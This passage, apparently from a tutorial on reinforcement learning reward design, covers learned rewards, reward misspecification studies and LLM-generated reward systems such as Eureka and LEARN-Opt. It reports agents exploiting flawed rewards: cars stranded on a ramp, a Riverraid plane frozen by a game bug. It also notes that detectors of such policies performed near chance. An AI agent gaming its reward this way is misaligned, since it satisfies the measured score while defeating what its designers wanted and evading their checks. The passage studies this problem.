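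In a separate grid task, averaging five learned rewards prevented the failures, because a single network sometimes gave very high rewards in places that were rare in its training data. Gleave and colleagues had found a similar gap with adversarial imitation in their maze, where the agents trained alongside the two learned rewards scored about −5 points and new agents trained on the same rewards scored about −27 and −31.

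These results suggest testing a learned Hopper reward on an untrained policy that constantly falls. If the reward was learned only from comparisons between upright Hoppers, it may not help this policy improve. Ending episodes when the Hopper falls can hide this problem, as the Hopper trained on a constant reward showed, so the test should use fixed-length episodes.

### More capable agents and flawed rewards

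A training run that shows no problems is evidence only about the agent that was trained. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored the agents on the true ones. They made agents more capable mainly by using larger networks, but also through longer training, finer control over actions and better observations.

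More capable agents scored worse on the true reward with five of the nine rewards, and the drop was sudden with four of those. In one traffic task, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto a highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, stranding its passengers but keeping the many cars on the highway moving fast.

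Riverraid is the closest example to an alive bonus combined with a control cost. The true reward was for keeping a plane alive while moving it smoothly, and the flawed reward penalised jerky movement too little. Training improved both scores at first, but then the true score fell. The same flaw did no harm with a larger network, so the result depends on whether "more capable" means trained for longer or built with a larger network. In another version, the agent earned reward for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, so it survived without flying anywhere, much like a Hopper that collects its alive bonus by standing still.

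Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 episodes per agent. It was a poor warning sign, because in most cases it was clearly positive even though the agents were exploiting the flaw. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

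McKinney and colleagues' later result doesn't test the same claim, although more training again led to worse behaviour. They gave more training to the agent that supplied the examples, and the learned reward deteriorated.

In many locomotion cases, odd behaviour disappears when the agent learns better, as with the HalfCheetahs that stopped wriggling on their backs once they explored better. It therefore helps to repeat a test with a stronger learner. If the odd behaviour disappears and the return rises, the weaker agent was stuck in a local optimum. If the return rises and the behaviour gets odder, the reward is probably at fault. Neither result guarantees how an agent more capable than the strongest one tested would behave.

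### Scoring behaviour with a separate metric

A researcher can also measure the behaviour directly, without using the training reward. Automated reward design depends on this. Eureka, a system from 2023, gives a language model the source code of a simulated task and asks it to write several rewards as short programs. It trains a policy on each reward and scores the policies with a human-written metric. The language model then uses the scores and a record of how each reward term changed during training to write improved versions.

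*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) introduces LEARN-Opt, a system that removes the human metric. Given a written description of the robot and the task, a language model writes both the rewards and the programs that evaluate the resulting policies. Three of these programs vote on the best candidate, and the model then writes variations of it.

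Cardenoso and Caarls compared the systems by running each one ten times with a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano. They scored the Ant and the Humanoid by mean forward speed alone. The table gives the results on four random seeds that the search had not used. The default rewards come from the simulator, Isaac Lab.

| Robot | Default reward | Eureka, best run | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, best run | LEARN-Opt, average |
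|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7.04 | 7.82 | 5.55 | 8.07 | 5.30 |
| Humanoid | 5.79 | 5.90 | 3.99 | 5.42 | 4.46 |

The average generated reward was worse than the default for both robots, so a user would have to repeat the search and keep the best result. A human metric helped on the Ant, where a version of LEARN-Opt that chose its candidates by mean speed averaged 7.01.

Mean speed suits the task as Cardenoso and Caarls stated it, running forward as fast as possible. It doesn't show whether a Humanoid is hopping on one leg or an Ant is wasting effort, and it may not reflect falls. If the average covers only the steps before a fall, the dive ranks first among the four Hoppers at 3 metres per second. If it covers all 1,000 steps, with speed counted as zero after the fall, the steady hop ranks first at 2 metres per second and the dive drops to 0.15. Standing is last either way, so the engineer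 would still object to the ranking.

Another weakness of LEARN-Opt is that the same description guides both the rewards and the metrics. If the description never mentions posture, the search is unlikely to favour a robot that stays upright. Cardenoso and Caarls checked how often the automatic evaluators picked the same candidate as the human metrics, which measured speed for the Ant and the Humanoid.

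A policy is less likely to score well by accident on several metrics than on one. Speed and survival time together distinguish all four Hoppers, and average squared torque would reveal a wasteful gait. Researchers should also report the return. Knox and colleagues found that most of the shaped driving rewards they studied came from papers that judged policies only by measures other than return, such as collisions, so readers could not tell whether crashing had earned a high return.
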